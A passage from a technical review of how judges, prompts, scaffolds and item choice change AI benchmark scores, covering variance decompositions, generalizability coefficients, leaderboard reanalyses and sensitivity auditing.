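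Developers can also exploit configuration effects by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Messing estimated that with 27 versions of equal quality, this would add 56 points on the site's Elo rating scale if a single judge and prompt did the scoring, and 32 points if the score averaged three judges and five prompts. Part of each gain comes from the limited number of comparisons, so with 3,464 votes per model the projected gains fall to 41 and 7 points. The single-configuration gain remains larger because more votes do not average out the quirks of one judge and prompt.

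The same reasoning applies to scaffolds. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is the benchmark of command-line tasks that Anthropic used in its resource experiment. The intervals on its leaderboard reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six scaffolds and estimated that the interaction between model and scaffold has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When the intervals also account for this interaction and for the choice of tasks, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

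If the interaction between model and scaffold has a standard deviation of 3.5 points for each model, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 5 points. Even with unlimited tasks, an evaluator would therefore need to measure a gap of nearly 10 points under one scaffold to be confident that it holds across scaffolds. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal or that two settings matter equally. Models far apart on the leaderboard may still be easy to separate, and a customer who will use only the leaderboard's scaffold can ignore its interaction with the model.

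### More items or more judges

Messing's analysis does not separate the interaction between the model under test and the judge, which matters most when an evaluator compares models. A judge affects the comparison if it favours a particular model, but not if it is equally lenient to all of them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this interaction with 350,000 ratings. The main experiment used 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each), nine judges and three repeats. The items came from three public benchmarks of open-ended answers (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set of items that Anand selected because systems' scores on them differed widely.

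The generalizability coefficient measures how reliably a design separates systems, on a scale from 0 to 1:

G = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ))

Here σ²ₛ is the variance between systems, σ²ₛᵢ and σ²ₛⱼ are the variances of the system–item and system–judge interactions, σ²ₛᵢⱼ is the variance of the three-way interaction, and σ²ₑ is the replicate noise. The numbers of items, judges and repeats are nᵢ, nⱼ and nᵣ. With one judge, the coefficient approaches σ²ₛ/(σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ) as the number of items grows. If σ²ₛ is 6 and σ²ₛⱼ is 4, it cannot exceed 0.6, however many items the evaluator adds. A second judge raises the limit to 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75.

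Anand uses 0.8 as the conventional threshold for a reliable measurement. With all nine judges in the analysis, the single-judge limits were all below this threshold, at 0.600 for MT-Bench, 0.706 for AlpacaEval 2, 0.746 for the selected items and 0.792 for Arena-Hard. Under the formula, judges saturate as well as items, although Anand summarises the result as "Items saturate; judges do not". With 30 items, the term σ²ₛᵢ/30 remains however many judges the evaluator uses, which is partly why MT-Bench would need 25 judges to reach 0.8.

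These limits also depend on which judges are used. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, an outdated one, and a second copy of one model from a different provider. With only the six current judges, the limit for MT-Bench rose from 0.600 to 0.798, and the limits for the other three sets of items exceeded 0.8. Including a weak judge makes the choice of judge appear more important, just as including a poor prompt increased the prompt's Sobol index in the earlier example.

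Changing the scoring method can help more than adding judges. On the same MT-Bench prompts, replacing a generic 0-to-5 scale with the benchmark's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. When judges compared two answers instead of rating them separately, the single-judge limit rose to 0.986. But the comparisons introduced a different bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. An evaluator can offset this by running every comparison in both orders.

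The smallest difference the design can reliably detect between two systems is about 1.96 × √(2σ²), where σ² is the sum of all the terms after σ²ₛ in the denominator of G. For 30 items, one judge and one run, this was 0.58 to 1.24 points on the 0-to-5 scale. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points. Many of those improvements may be real, but a design of this size could not reliably detect them. These thresholds come from the nine-judge analysis, so they are probably too high for someone who uses only good current judges.

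A technical fault almost spoiled the measurement of replicate noise. The service that relayed Anand's requests had reused stored responses, so 99.8% of the repeated ratings were at first exact copies. An evaluator who didn't notice would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

### Sobol indices for five agent components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components, each either on or off. The components were instructions for planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. In the main experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different sources. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the reference answer.

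Liu does not report Sobol indices, but the paper lists all 32 scores, so anyone can calculate them. With each component equally likely to be on or off, they are as follows:

| Component | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Planning | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Memory | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Structured reasoning | Under 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Reflection | Under 0.01 | 0.06 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.916, the same share of variance that Liu's regression without interactions explains. The two values are always equal when an experiment includes every combination once. For the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, the first-order index of tool use is even higher, at 0.975.

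Part of the index for tool use may be an artefact. The tool instructions included directions for submitting a final answer, which configurations without tools therefore lacked. Those configurations scored 0.04 on average, compared with 0.20 for configurations with tools. Liu acknowledges that the result reflects both the tools and the means of submitting an answer.

Noise could account for most of the small total indices, because each of the 32 scores came from one run. Liu used ten random seeds to repeat some configurations that included tools, and the scores had standard deviations of 0.027 to 0.049. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 would give a component with no effect a total index of about 0.06, the same as three of the components have.

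In the 16 configurations with tools, the components do not seem to act mostly independently. The first-order indices are 0.17 for planning, 0.13 for memory, 0.05 for structured reasoning and 0.01 for reflection, and interactions and noise account for the other 63% of the variance. Liu concludes from the regression that the components do mostly act independently, so developers can assess each one separately. But the regression fits all 32 scores well mainly because tool use separates them into a high group and a low one.

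The ten-seed experiment gives stronger evidence that adding components can lower scores. Tools alone averaged 0.233, while all five components averaged 0.177 (p = 0.023). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best combination was tools, structured reasoning and reflection, which reached 43% accuracy, compared with 24% for all five components. Liu argues that a developer who started with tools and added one component at a time would stop immediately on GSM8K and miss this combination. The paper's table contradicts this claim, because adding reflection to tools raises accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%.

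### Scaffolds on GAIA

Liu's components were short instructions in a prompt. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) instead compared three complete scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The first, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third has the model write a full plan and then carry it out. Five models attempted each question three times with each scaffold.

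The largest gap was 28 percentage points, on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude attempts that failed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. Counting those attempts as wrong answers halves the largest gap for Opus on these questions, to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds.

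The effect of the scaffold also differed between models (p < 0.0001 in a mixed-effects logistic model). On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on the harder questions.

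ReAct also had different tools from the other scaffolds, including a full web browser instead of a search tool. The 28 points therefore reflect the combined effect of structure and tools. Only the comparison between the other two scaffolds shows the effect of structure alone.

### A 2% share of variance and a 28-point range

In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the scaffold explained between 0.1% and 2.5% of the variance in each model's results. Yet the gap between the best and worst scaffold on a benchmark, averaged over benchmarks, ranged from 6 percentage points for the least sensitive model to 28 for the most sensitive.

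The experiment tested six models on four benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinions) and appropriate refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds: ReAct, map-reduce, and one in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers. The analysis used 60,112 responses, each scored as safe or unsafe.

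DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest average gap, at 27.7 points, but the scaffold explained only 2.1% of the variance in whether its responses were safe. Its overall rates of safe responses were 70.2% for direct answers, 71.2% for ReAct, 70.8% with the critic and 55.1% for map-reduce. The variance between these four rates is about 0.0046. Each response counts as 1 if safe and 0 if not, so with an average safe rate of 66.8%, the variance of individual responses is 0.668 × 0.332 = 0.222. Dividing 0.0046 by 0.222 gives 2.1%.

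The 2.1% is small because single pass-or-fail results vary widely from item to item. Averaging removes most of this variation. If each rate came from 2,600 fresh items, its sampling variance would be 0.222/2,600, or about 0.00009, and the same scaffold effect would explain 98% of the variance between rates. The 2.1% measures how well the scaffold predicts one response, while the 98% measures how much it matters for the benchmark result.

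Opposite effects on different benchmarks can also cancel out. Llama 4's overall rates ranged from 67.0% to 70.8%, so the scaffold explained 0.1% of its variance, but the average gap within a benchmark was 13.6 points. Opposite effects on different models can cancel out too. Map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy benchmark by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, leaving the average over five models almost unchanged.

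Much of map-reduce's effect came from a change in the format of the questions. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, the parts usually lacked the answer options. On a sample of 200 bias and truthfulness questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the measured safety rate by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and 19.6 on sycophancy. A judge graded the open-ended answers and a program graded the others, so these differences include any effect of the scoring method.

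Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient for a single safety score averaged over all four benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The calculation included only five models, too few to tell whether such a score ranks models reliably or not at all.

### Screening 15 prompt components in 21 runs

A full factorial design like Liu's needs 32 configurations for five components, but 32,768 for 15. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) propose a much smaller design for cases where every configuration must contain the same number of components. Their example uses 15 prompt components, such as a role for the model, worked examples or an instruction to check the answer. Each prompt contains exactly three, because models follow instructions less well when given many at once. There are 455 such prompts, and the researchers tested 21 of them on GSM8K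 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

The method chooses these prompts so that each component, and each pair of components, appears about equally often. Twenty-one prompts with three components each have 63 places to fill, so each component can appear in four or five prompts. An algorithm starts with a rough design and repeatedly swaps one component in a prompt for another, penalising uneven counts of components and pairs.

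By comparison, Morris screening with ten paths would take 160 runs for 15 components, and its paths would break the rule of three components per prompt. The smaller 21-prompt design loses most of the information about interactions. Fifteen components form 105 pairs, but 21 prompts contain at most 63 of them, so at least 42 are never tested. Xie and colleagues also left interactions out of the simulations they used to test how well designs identify the important components. If instructions for reasoning and reflection help only in combination, as some of Liu's scores suggest, the design could miss both.

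Because the number of components is fixed, adding one always requires removing another. The experiment can therefore show that worked examples help more than a role, but not whether either helps at all.

Noise limits the precision further. If each run has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between the average scores with and without a component has a standard error of about 1.6 points, even if the other components have no effect. The design should therefore find a component that adds 8 points, but it could easily miss one that adds 2. An evaluator could use the design to shortlist a few components, then run every combination of them.

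### Why the studies disagree

The largest source of variation differs from study to study:

| Experiment | Largest reported source | A small source | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, AILuminate | Judge, 43.8% | Prompt wording alone, under 0.5% | Variance of the average rating |
| Messing, MMLU | Items, 79.9% | Prompt, 2.7% | Variance of the average score |
| Gringras | Benchmark, 15.1% | Scaffold, 0.5% | Variance of single responses |
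| Liu | Tool use, 86% | Reflection, under 1% | Variance between 32 scores |

The last column explains much of the disagreement. Gringras's 0.5% and Liu's 86% both describe parts of a scaffold's effect, but Gringras analyzed single responses, which contain far more random variation than the 100-question averages Liu used. To compare the two, an evaluator would have to convert both into percentage points on the same kind of score.

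The experiments also differed in what they varied. MMLU has no judge, so the judge cannot affect its scores. The benchmark is the largest source of variation in Gringras's experiment because the average safe rate for direct answers was 34% on sycophancy and 91% on bias. Those benchmarks measure different kinds of behaviour, so the difference counts as measurement error only if someone treats them as interchangeable.

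As in the studies of training, a few faulty configurations can decide which setting ranks first. The fifth MMLU prompt, Liu's configurations without tools, and map-reduce all left out something the model needed to answer properly. Evaluators can look for these faults by reading a few transcripts from every configuration before calculating any shares.

The ranking could change with the model even when the settings and units were identical. In Liu's experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five components, whereas the extra components clearly hurt the small Llama model's performance. Starace found large scaffold effects for a much stronger model on harder tasks, so more capable models do not necessarily have stable scores. Messing recommends running a small crossed pilot for each new evaluation. In one test, a pilot one-eighth the size of the full experiment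 led to the same broad advice about where to spend the budget.

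## Statistical models fitted to existing benchmark records

Messing, Liu and the other researchers in the previous section ran evaluations specifically to vary their settings. Fitting a statistical model to existing results, such as the records behind a public leaderboard, takes much less compute. Given-data estimators of Sobol indices also use existing runs, but they need settings that varied independently, which is rare on a leaderboard. A statistical model can partly make up for this with assumptions, for example that item difficulties follow a normal distribution.

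### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things an evaluator may want to know. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it does on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have contained.

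Suppose a benchmark has n questions and the model attempts each one r times. Let pᵢ be the chance that it answers question i correctly. The variance of a single answer has two parts. The between-question part, B, is the variance of pᵢ across questions, and the within-question part, W, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variance of the score is then

W/(nr) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy

B/n + W/(nr) as an estimate of generalized accuracy

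For a model that averages 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, B and W add up to 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177. If B is 0.140 and W is 0.037 (an invented split), the 95% margins of error are:

| | One attempt per question | Ten attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±2.7 points | ±0.8 points |
| Generalized accuracy | ±5.9 points | ±5.3 points |

Repeating the questions cannot bring the margin for generalized accuracy below 5.2 points, because the evaluator still has only 198 of them. Many evaluators divide the standard deviation of the results by √n, which gives ±5.9 points here. This margin is correct for generalized accuracy with one attempt per question, but it is more than twice as wide as it should be for benchmark accuracy.

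Keller and colleagues analysed 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The usual intervals were much too wide for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the benchmark's own questions. They were valid for generalized accuracy, which covers a wider set of questions, but repeated attempts narrowed them and a generalized linear mixed model narrowed them further. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, shows the same pattern in the intervals for GPQA-Diamond.

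In its simplest form, a generalized linear mixed model for these data is

log[pᵢₘ / (1 − pᵢₘ)] = aₘ − dᵢ, with dᵢ drawn from a normal distribution

where pᵢₘ is the chance that model m answers question i correctly, aₘ is the model's ability and dᵢ is the question's difficulty. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Averaging pᵢₘ over the benchmark's own questions gives benchmark accuracy, and averaging it over the whole distribution of difficulties gives generalized accuracy. The extra precision is only as reliable as the assumed distribution.

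The variance split also shows whether to add questions or repeats. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, so the variance of a single answer was roughly the same for both. Inconsistent answers to the same question, rather than differences between questions, accounted for a larger share of that variance on "Formal Fallacies" than on "Penguins in a Table", so repeats would help more on "Formal Fallacies". The difficulty estimates can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

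### Why log-odds and percentages give different shares

A fixed change in log-odds moves a score by more percentage points near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a score of 50% to 27%, but a score of 5% only to 1.9%. Differences between items or settings on a very hard benchmark can therefore look small in percentage points and large in log-odds.

Noise also means something different on each scale. On the probability scale, the noise in a pass-or-fail result has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a pass. A log-odds model instead treats each result as a hidden score plus random noise, with a pass whenever the sum is above zero. This noise has a variance fixed by convention at π²/3, or about 3.29.

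Suppose a model has a 1% chance of passing each of half the items and a 19% chance of passing each of the others. On the probability scale, the variance between items is 0.09² = 0.0081 and the total variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so items explain 9% of the variance. The corresponding log-odds are −4.60 and −1.45, which have a variance of 2.47, so on the log-odds scale items explain 2.47/(2.47 + 3.29) = 43%.

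Both figures are correct, but they are not interchangeable. The 9% measures how well the choice of item predicts a single result, while the 43% measures how much items differ in underlying difficulty.

### Five decompositions of one agent leaderboard

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) compares both scales on data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project of researchers at Princeton University. The data consist of 29,923 attempts at 1,117 items from nine benchmarks, by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. A model run at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models. The paper fits a linear model, which treats a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and a generalized model, which works in log-odds. It also fits a Bayesian version of each and uses a method based on the distances between pairs of results.

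| Share of variance | Linear | Bayesian linear | Generalized | Bayesian generalized | Distance-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items, all benchmarks | 25.2% | 23.4% | 32.8% | 29.7% | 11.7% |
| Benchmark | 7.5% | 10.8% | 25.9% | 29.9% | 2.3% |
| Model | 2.6% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Residual, all benchmarks | 45.6% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 16.8% | 30.2% |
| Residual, SciCode only | 58.4% | 55.3% | 15.0% | 10.5% | None |
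| Scaffold, SWE-bench Verified Mini only | 24.6% | 64.5% | 10.3% | 26.0% | 7.3% |

The residual is the variance that the named sources and their interactions do not explain. The linear models assign it almost half of the total variance, and the generalized models assign it a quarter or less. The gap is widest on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark on which every model scored below 10%, much like the example with 1% and 19%. Hardy and colleagues conclude that linear models of pass-or-fail data overstate noise and understate the named sources. This is right for comparing underlying difficulty or ability, but the larger residual also reflects how hard it is to predict a single result. The leaderboard rarely has more than one attempt by the same model at the same item with the same scaffold, so neither type of statistical model can show how much results would change on a rerun.

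The distance-based method assigns 40% to 57% of the variation within each benchmark to interactions between items and models, compared with 2% to 12% for the Bayesian generalized model. The small size of the groups explains this difference better than the researchers' suggestion that the method may detect nonlinear patterns the other methods miss. The 29,923 attempts fall into 18,856 combinations of item and model, an average of 1.6 per combination, and even a random grouping into that many combinations would explain about 63% of the sum of squares. The method is unlikely to be detecting nonlinear patterns here because the distance between two results is either 0 or 1 and equals its own square, which reduces the method to ordinary sums of squares.

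Under all five methods, the model explains only 1.5% to 3.3% of the variance in single results. In the Bayesian generalized analysis, the 95% interval for the variance between models reaches zero on several benchmarks, so the data there are consistent with no differences between models that persist across scaffolds. The conventional generalized analysis does not show this uncertainty. On AssistantBench, it attributes none of the variance to either the model or the scaffold, while the Bayesian analysis attributes 2.4% to the model and 18.1% to the scaffold.

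### When the prior decides

The methods' estimates differ most for the scaffold's share on SWE-bench Verified Mini, which ranges from 7.3% to 64.5%. The leaderboard has results for 24 models and two scaffolds on this benchmark, but only 26 model-scaffold combinations, so only two models have results with both scaffolds. Any other comparison between the scaffolds also compares different models.

With so few comparisons, a Bayesian analysis depends heavily on its prior, the distribution the analyst assumes before seeing the data. The researchers used the same prior for standard deviations on both scales, with a typical size of 2.5. That is moderate in log-odds, but the standard deviation of a result that is always either 0 or 1 cannot exceed 0.5. The prior therefore allowed for impossibly large scaffold effects in the linear model, which probably explains much of the 64.5%.

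*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives an example in which the prior largely determines the result. In its simulation, model B is slightly better than model A. Resampling the test data gives a 95% interval of −5.9 to 1.0 points for A's advantage over B, which includes zero and so does not show which model is better. A Bayesian interval of −2.1 to −0.3 points correctly favours B, but its prior was equivalent to about 4,000 earlier answers per model, with B correct on 52.5% and A on 50%. The narrower interval is justified only if the evaluator has that much earlier evidence.

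### Contributors to the Open LLM Leaderboard

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models on six benchmarks. They divided the variance in scores among the benchmark, the model's architecture, the contributor who submitted it and its deployment type (for example, pretrained only or tuned for chat).

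The benchmark accounted for 43.1% of the variance, the contributor for 8.6%, the architecture for 4.2% and the deployment type for 1.9%. Interactions and the residual accounted for the rest. Differences in average difficulty between benchmarks do not affect a ranking of models tested on the same six benchmarks. Excluding the benchmark's share of the variance raises the contributor's share to about 15%. Adjusting for model size lowered the contributor's share of the total to 7.8% and raised the architecture's to 6.3%, so the contributor's lead over the architecture depends partly on how the analyst treats size.

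A contributor's share combines the effects of training data, computing power, tuning methods and missing documentation, so it should not be read as the effect of a person or company. Many submissions are modified versions of the same few base models, so 4,000 entries provide less evidence than 4,000 independent models would.

The researchers also ranked the models by an estimate of general ability that adjusts for size, tuning and contributor. About 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. The highest ranks therefore depend on the method, though this does not show that the adjusted ranking is better. The study of agents offers some evidence for adjustment from four other benchmarks. Its adjusted ranking had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with results on those benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by average score. However, each comparison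 involved only 6 to 20 models, and all four intervals for the improvement included zero.

### Treating prompts as draws from a distribution

Some records do contain results for many prompts, but only a few answers for each. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimate how much accuracy varies across prompts by treating each prompt template the way earlier researchers treated a test item. Let pⱼ be the accuracy with prompt j, and yⱼ the number of correct answers among the mⱼ that the evaluator has for it. Then

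yⱼ follows a binomial distribution with mⱼ trials and success probability pⱼ

pⱼ follows a weighted mixture of beta distributions, Beta(α₁, β₁), Beta(α₂, β₂) and so on

A beta distribution is a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The method finds the curves that make the observed counts most likely, and uses a penalty for extra parameters to set the number of curves, from one to four. It can work with so few answers per prompt because it is not meant to measure each prompt accurately.

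If one beta distribution is enough to describe how accuracy varies across prompts, the choice of prompt explains 1/(α + β + 1) of the variance of a single answer. With α = 58 and β = 25, the average accuracy is 70%, the standard deviation across prompts is 5 points, and the prompt's share of the variance is 1/84, or 1.2%. As in the scaffold experiments, accuracy can differ by many points between configurations even when the configuration explains only a small share of the variance of single answers.

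The researchers tested the method on a dataset with complete results for many prompts on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and LMentry, a set of elementary language tasks. For MMLU, they used 300 answers, an average of three per prompt, to estimate the distribution of accuracy over 100 prompts. The estimate was off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 for pIRT, an older method that estimates an effect for every prompt and question. Across all three benchmarks and five sample sizes, the new method's errors were 46% smaller on average. A version of pIRT that also uses information about the text of the prompts and questions was more accurate on BIG-Bench Hard and, with larger samples, on MMLU.

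An error of 3.7 points is still large for measuring sensitivity. In the 70% example, an evaluator who knew the average and assumed that all prompts were equally good would be off by only about 4 points. With three answers per prompt, chance alone gives the observed accuracies a standard deviation of 26 points, which would hide a true spread of 5 points. Three answers per prompt can therefore probably reveal only large differences between prompts.

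The method also does not account for some questions being harder than others under every prompt. If the evaluator gives every prompt the same questions, scores vary less by chance than a binomial distribution predicts, and the method may treat real prompt effects as noise. Tironi and colleagues suggest using it for other settings, such as sampling temperature. But a single distribution over mixed configurations shows only how much the score varies, not which setting causes the variation.

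### What leaderboard records leave out

As with Sobol indices, a setting that never varied gets no share of the variance. The decomposition of the Open LLM Leaderboard has no term for the prompt, and the decomposition of the agent leaderboard has no term for the judge.

Other settings vary only together with something else, as when a prompt is always used with tools. Similarly, if two developers each submit their own model with their own scaffold, the gap between their scores could come from the models, the scaffolds or both. A Bayesian model will still divide the gap between models and scaffolds, but the division depends on the prior and on any other results that connect the two systems.

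On the agent leaderboard, 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the data cannot show whether each of these is good in general or just suits its benchmark. The pooled analysis relies on the other two scaffolds, which appear on several benchmarks, and on nine models that appear on every benchmark. Hardy and colleagues argue that this overlap is enough to estimate the overall sizes of the effects, but not to predict what would happen if a developer replaced one scaffold with another.

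Selective submission makes scores look more stable as well as higher. Suppose many developers with equally good models each try ten configurations, whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and submit only the best. Their published scores have a standard deviation of only about 1.8 points, because the best of ten scores varies less than a single score. An analyst using these published scores would underestimate the variance between configurations by almost two-thirds. Correcting the estimate requires the unpublished results, or at least the number of attempts behind each submission.

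### More items or more configurations

Existing benchmark records and designed experiments can both help an evaluator decide whether to spend money on more items or more configurations. On the agent leaderboard, the generalizability coefficient for ranking complete systems (a model with its scaffold) ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 across benchmarks. For ranking models regardless of scaffold, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding unlimited items would raise these model coefficients by at most 0.097.

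Adding items to GAIA would barely improve its coefficient for ranking models, which is 0.318 with the current 165 items and would be only 0.325 with unlimited items. The rest of the error comes from models that do better with one scaffold than another. By the study's formula, doubling the number of scaffolds halves this part of the error and raises the coefficient with unlimited items to about 0.49. If the aim is to rank general ability at agent tasks, spreading a fixed number of items over all nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75.

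Anand's designed experiment led to the same advice about judges, since extra items could not remove the error from using only one judge. Messing's experiment on MMLU supported adding items first, but it did not vary the judge or scaffold. Estimating the generalized accuracy of one model in one fixed configuration also requires more items, as the NIST formula shows.

The answer also depends on how widely the evaluator wants the result to apply. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a designed study in which three language models rated the appropriateness of language learners' responses under four prompts. The coefficient was 0.93 when the three models were treated as a sample of all capable judges, and 0.98 when the result was meant to apply only to those three. Adding judges is worthwhile only if the result is meant to apply to other judges too.

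Designed experiments are clearly better for measuring the size of an effect. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the estimated agreement between the rankings from two scaffolds was 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Starace avoided much of this uncertainty by running every model with every scaffold. A leaderboard could do the same by running the combinations of model and scaffold missing from its records. SWE-bench Verified Mini is missing 22, and running them on all 50 items would take 1,100 attempts, less than 4% of the number already in the data.

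## What sensitivity analysis cannot establish about an evaluation

An evaluator who runs every combination of settings, repeats the noisy ones and calculates every index correctly learns which settings change the score and by how much. Anyone who relies on the score still has to assume that it measures the right thing and that the model will behave outside the test as it did inside it.

### A stable score for the wrong thing

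Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, distinguish reliability, which is how consistent the results are when someone repeats the investigation, from validity, which is how faithfully the results represent the real phenomenon. Sensitivity analysis deals mainly with reliability.

A benchmark can be reliable and still fail to measure part of what it is meant to measure. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes tests of AI agents on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. The researchers used a language model to check the transcripts for broken rules, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. An accuracy score counts a failure the same way whether the agent formats a reply badly or wrongly charges a customer. If costly failures replaced the same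 number of harmless ones, the score would not change, and neither would any sensitivity index computed from it.

Errors in the answer key are just as hard to detect with sensitivity analysis, because they are the same in every run and so add nothing to the variance between configurations. The Princeton researchers found such errors in τ-bench, and when they kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent became better at predicting its own success.

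A benchmark whose answers were in the training data can look more reliable than a clean one. Suppose a model has an independent 50% chance of answering each of a benchmark's 200 items correctly, so its expected score is 50%. If the model memorised the answers to 80 of the items during training and always recalls them, its expected score rises to 70%, and the standard deviation of its score across repeated runs falls from about 3.5 to 2.7 percentage points.

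| | No items memorised | 80 items memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 50% | 70% |
| Variance of the replicate noise | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Effect of a prompt that adds 10 points on unfamiliar items | 10 points | 6 points |

Memorisation inflates the score by 20 points and makes it vary less with chance and with the prompt. An evaluator who took stability as a sign of quality would therefore prefer the contaminated benchmark.

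Sensitivity analysis can expose this fault if the evaluator includes the source of the items as a setting to vary. If half the runs used the published items and half used new ones of the same difficulty, the averages would be 70% and 50%, and the source would explain a variance of 100. The method works here only because somebody already suspected contamination and wrote new items to test for it.

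Low reliability also limits validity. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and the outcome it is meant to predict cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, if measurement errors are unrelated to the outcome. In Anand's nine-judge analysis, a single judge on MT-Bench had a generalizability coefficient of at most 0.600, which limits the correlation to 0.77. Sensitivity analysis can therefore show that a score is too unreliable to predict much, but showing that a reliable score predicts anything requires evidence from actual use.

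Experiments on a model cannot settle some doubts about validity, because those doubts concern definitions. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a rule that hiring is unfair if any group is selected at less than 80% of the rate of the most selected group. An evaluator could find that a résumé-screening model keeps this ratio at 85% under every prompt, but the 80% threshold comes from legal tradition, and there is no evidence that it captures unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. Wilson and colleagues recommend reporting a risk estimate together with how strong the knowledge behind it is.

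### Ranges that flatter the result

In a 2016 paper on crop models, Paleari and Confalonieri examined how sensitivity results change with the assumed parameter distributions, and warned that modellers probably overlook this. The effect can be large, as the excluded prompt in Messing's MMLU experiment showed.

A developer can make an evaluation look less sensitive to the prompt, without any error in the arithmetic, by reporting only templates with similar scores. Suppose ten prompt templates give average scores of 58, 61, 63, 64, 66, 67, 67, 68, 70 and 76, and the other settings add a variance of 20 without interacting with the prompt. The variance between the templates is 22.4, so the prompt explains 53% of the total. If the developer reports only the three templates that scored 67, 67 and 68, the prompt's share falls to 1%.

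The results of a sensitivity analysis also depend on choices the analyst makes in setting it up. Razavi and colleagues note that measures based on small changes to an input, such as Morris screening, can depend heavily on the size of the change, and that analysts generally overlook this. A full description of such an analysis therefore has to include the size of the change as well as the input ranges.

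Andrea Saltelli and co-authors developed sensitivity auditing in the early 2010s to deal with problems that a technical analysis leaves out. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) describes it as an extension of sensitivity analysis to the whole modelling process, including the modellers' motives and hidden assumptions. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (2022) extends it to any number that informs policy, which would cover many evaluation scores. The audit follows seven rules, and each has a natural counterpart in an AI evaluation:

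| Rule | What an auditor could ask about an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Check for rhetorical use of mathematics | Do the indices clarify the result, or make a weak test look rigorous? |
| Hunt for assumptions | Which judge, grading script or scaffold did nobody vary? |
| Detect inflated or deflated uncertainty | Would someone with no stake in the result have chosen these ranges? |
| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Did the evaluator look for settings that could overturn the conclusion? |
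| Aim for transparency | Can outsiders inspect the configurations, item results and transcripts? |
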